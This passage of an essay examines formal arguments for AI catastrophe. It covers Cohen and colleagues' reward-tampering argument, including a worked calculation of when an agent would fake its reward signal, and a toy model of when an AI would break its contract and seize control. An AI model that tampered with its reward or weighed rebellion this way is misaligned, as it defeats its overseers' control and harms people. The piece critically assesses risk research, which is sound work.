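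Ismail models a human and a machine as the two players in a game. He proves that four assumptions can't all be true: the machine is superhuman, it can't perfectly predict the human's strategy, the human can see the machine's strategy, and the human responds to it as well as possible. In chess, for example, a player who can consult the opponent's engine at every move, and who plays both colours equally often, should do as well as the opponent. Ismail therefore recommends giving selected researchers access to research on superhuman machines. But the rules of his game are fixed, so the machine can't cut off the human's access, and whether a real machine could do so is a large part of the dispute.

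### An argument that goes all the way to catastrophe

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, goes much further than the theorems. It describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. As Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI could hypothesize either that it is rewarded for the number on the box or that it is rewarded for the number the camera reads. It can test which is right by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it.

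Their argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act on them rationally.
3. It is unlikely to have a large bias against the hypothesis about the camera.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
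6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Suppose the agent can keep the box at 0.6 by honest work and thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera is what counts. If it tests this by holding up the paper for one step, it loses at most 0.6. If the camera is what counts, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from the test is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, so the agent runs it. With ten steps left, the expected gain is 0.04, so the agent keeps working. Cohen therefore suggests short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the fourth assumption.

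An agent that learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees has a reason to guard the camera and the paper with all the resources it can get. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

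This argument includes people, learning, a contest between people and an AI, and extinction, which are most of what the theorems leave out. But its conclusion depends heavily on its last two assumptions, which are general statements about what advanced agents can do and don't describe how the contest would go. The host of Hear This Idea praised the argument for its precision and clear assumptions, and stressed that it describes one specific way AI could go wrong.

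Some critics rejected the idea that a trained agent would try to get reward, for the reasons Turner has given. One compared the agent to a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but leaves them alone because taking them would change his goals. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that someone keeps dropping into unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. It can do well only by working out what produces reward in each game and then pursuing it. This is a good reply for agents that have to learn from reward as they go, but it is weaker for a system that has finished its training and no longer receives reward.

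In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen himself notes that an agent that has stopped seeing rewards can't run the test. He concedes that this suggests the paper is missing the assumption that a test is possible, but excuses it on the technicality that an impossible test has an infinite cost. An agent that can't decide between the two hypotheses would try to satisfy both, by guarding the piece of paper and improving the world.

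Cohen wrote that post for the Future Fund's essay prize to argue that the risk of an existential catastrophe is above 35% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. He gave each route to survival a probability he considered optimistic: 20% that governments successfully ban dangerous agents, 28% that a smaller group stops everyone else from deploying them, 3% that nobody is careless, and 10% that at least one of the six assumptions fails in every dangerous system that careless people run. These add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe.

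Most of that figure comes from his judgement about politics. A reader who accepts the whole paper but gives the bans a 50% chance of success would put the risk at 9%. Cowen later asked Hendrycks how thoroughly somebody should validate a model before announcing such a number, and that question applies here too.

Cohen also called the paper "the only peer-reviewed argument that AI X-risk is likely" and said that professional computer scientists had certified it as valid. One commenter answered that peer review mainly shows that an author isn't a crank and has something interesting to say. Reviewers make mistakes, yet journals seldom retract papers, and a paper that one journal rejects can appear in another. Cohen insisted that reviewers aim to check validity, and offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. Another commenter welcomed the review because it would lead outsiders to take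 the paper more seriously.

The main dispute is whether real agents will fit the assumptions. Reviewers in 2022 had no way to check that, and even a perfect reviewer could have confirmed only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Another reader accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards, but couldn't see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions.

### Joining the partial models

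Scientists often use partial models. A model with a stationary Moon is good enough to check which way the rocket points at launch. Kovarik and colleagues hope that researchers can divide the question of AI risk into independent sub-problems and study each with a manageable model. The proxy theorem could then cover imperfect goals, and the power-seeking theorems the incentive to disrupt. Maier and colleagues join results of this kind into one chain, in which training errors and badly specified goals lead to Goodhart failures, which lead to loss of control unless developers limit optimization.

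A chain of theorems applies only to systems that satisfy every theorem's assumptions. If half of all systems fit one theorem and half fit another, the share that fits both could be anything from none to half. The sub-problems also seem to depend heavily on one another. Whether an AI keeps to a contract depends on whether it could escape enforcement, and whether users' choices favour obedient AIs depends on how well a disobedient one can pretend to obey.

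Disagreements about catastrophe are largely about these missing parts. Cowen could accept every theorem and still expect customers, contracts and rival AIs to keep the system cooperative. Hendrycks could make his case without the theorems, because his fear is based on competition. The partial models are legitimate answers to narrower questions, such as how much an owner loses by leaving something out of a proxy, but they can't settle whether to expect a catastrophe.

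A model that included contracts and escape could start out simple. Suppose an AI earns 10 in every period in which it honours its contract, and values a reward 10% less for each period it has to wait. Honouring the contract forever is then worth 100. An attempt to seize control instead yields 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that cares only about these payoffs will rebel if its chance of success is above 10%, and tripling its pay raises that threshold to 30%. An economist could easily add customers, competing firms and rival AIs. The hard part would be estimating the chance of success, which depends on how well people's restrictions on the AI hold, and none of the theorems provides that number.
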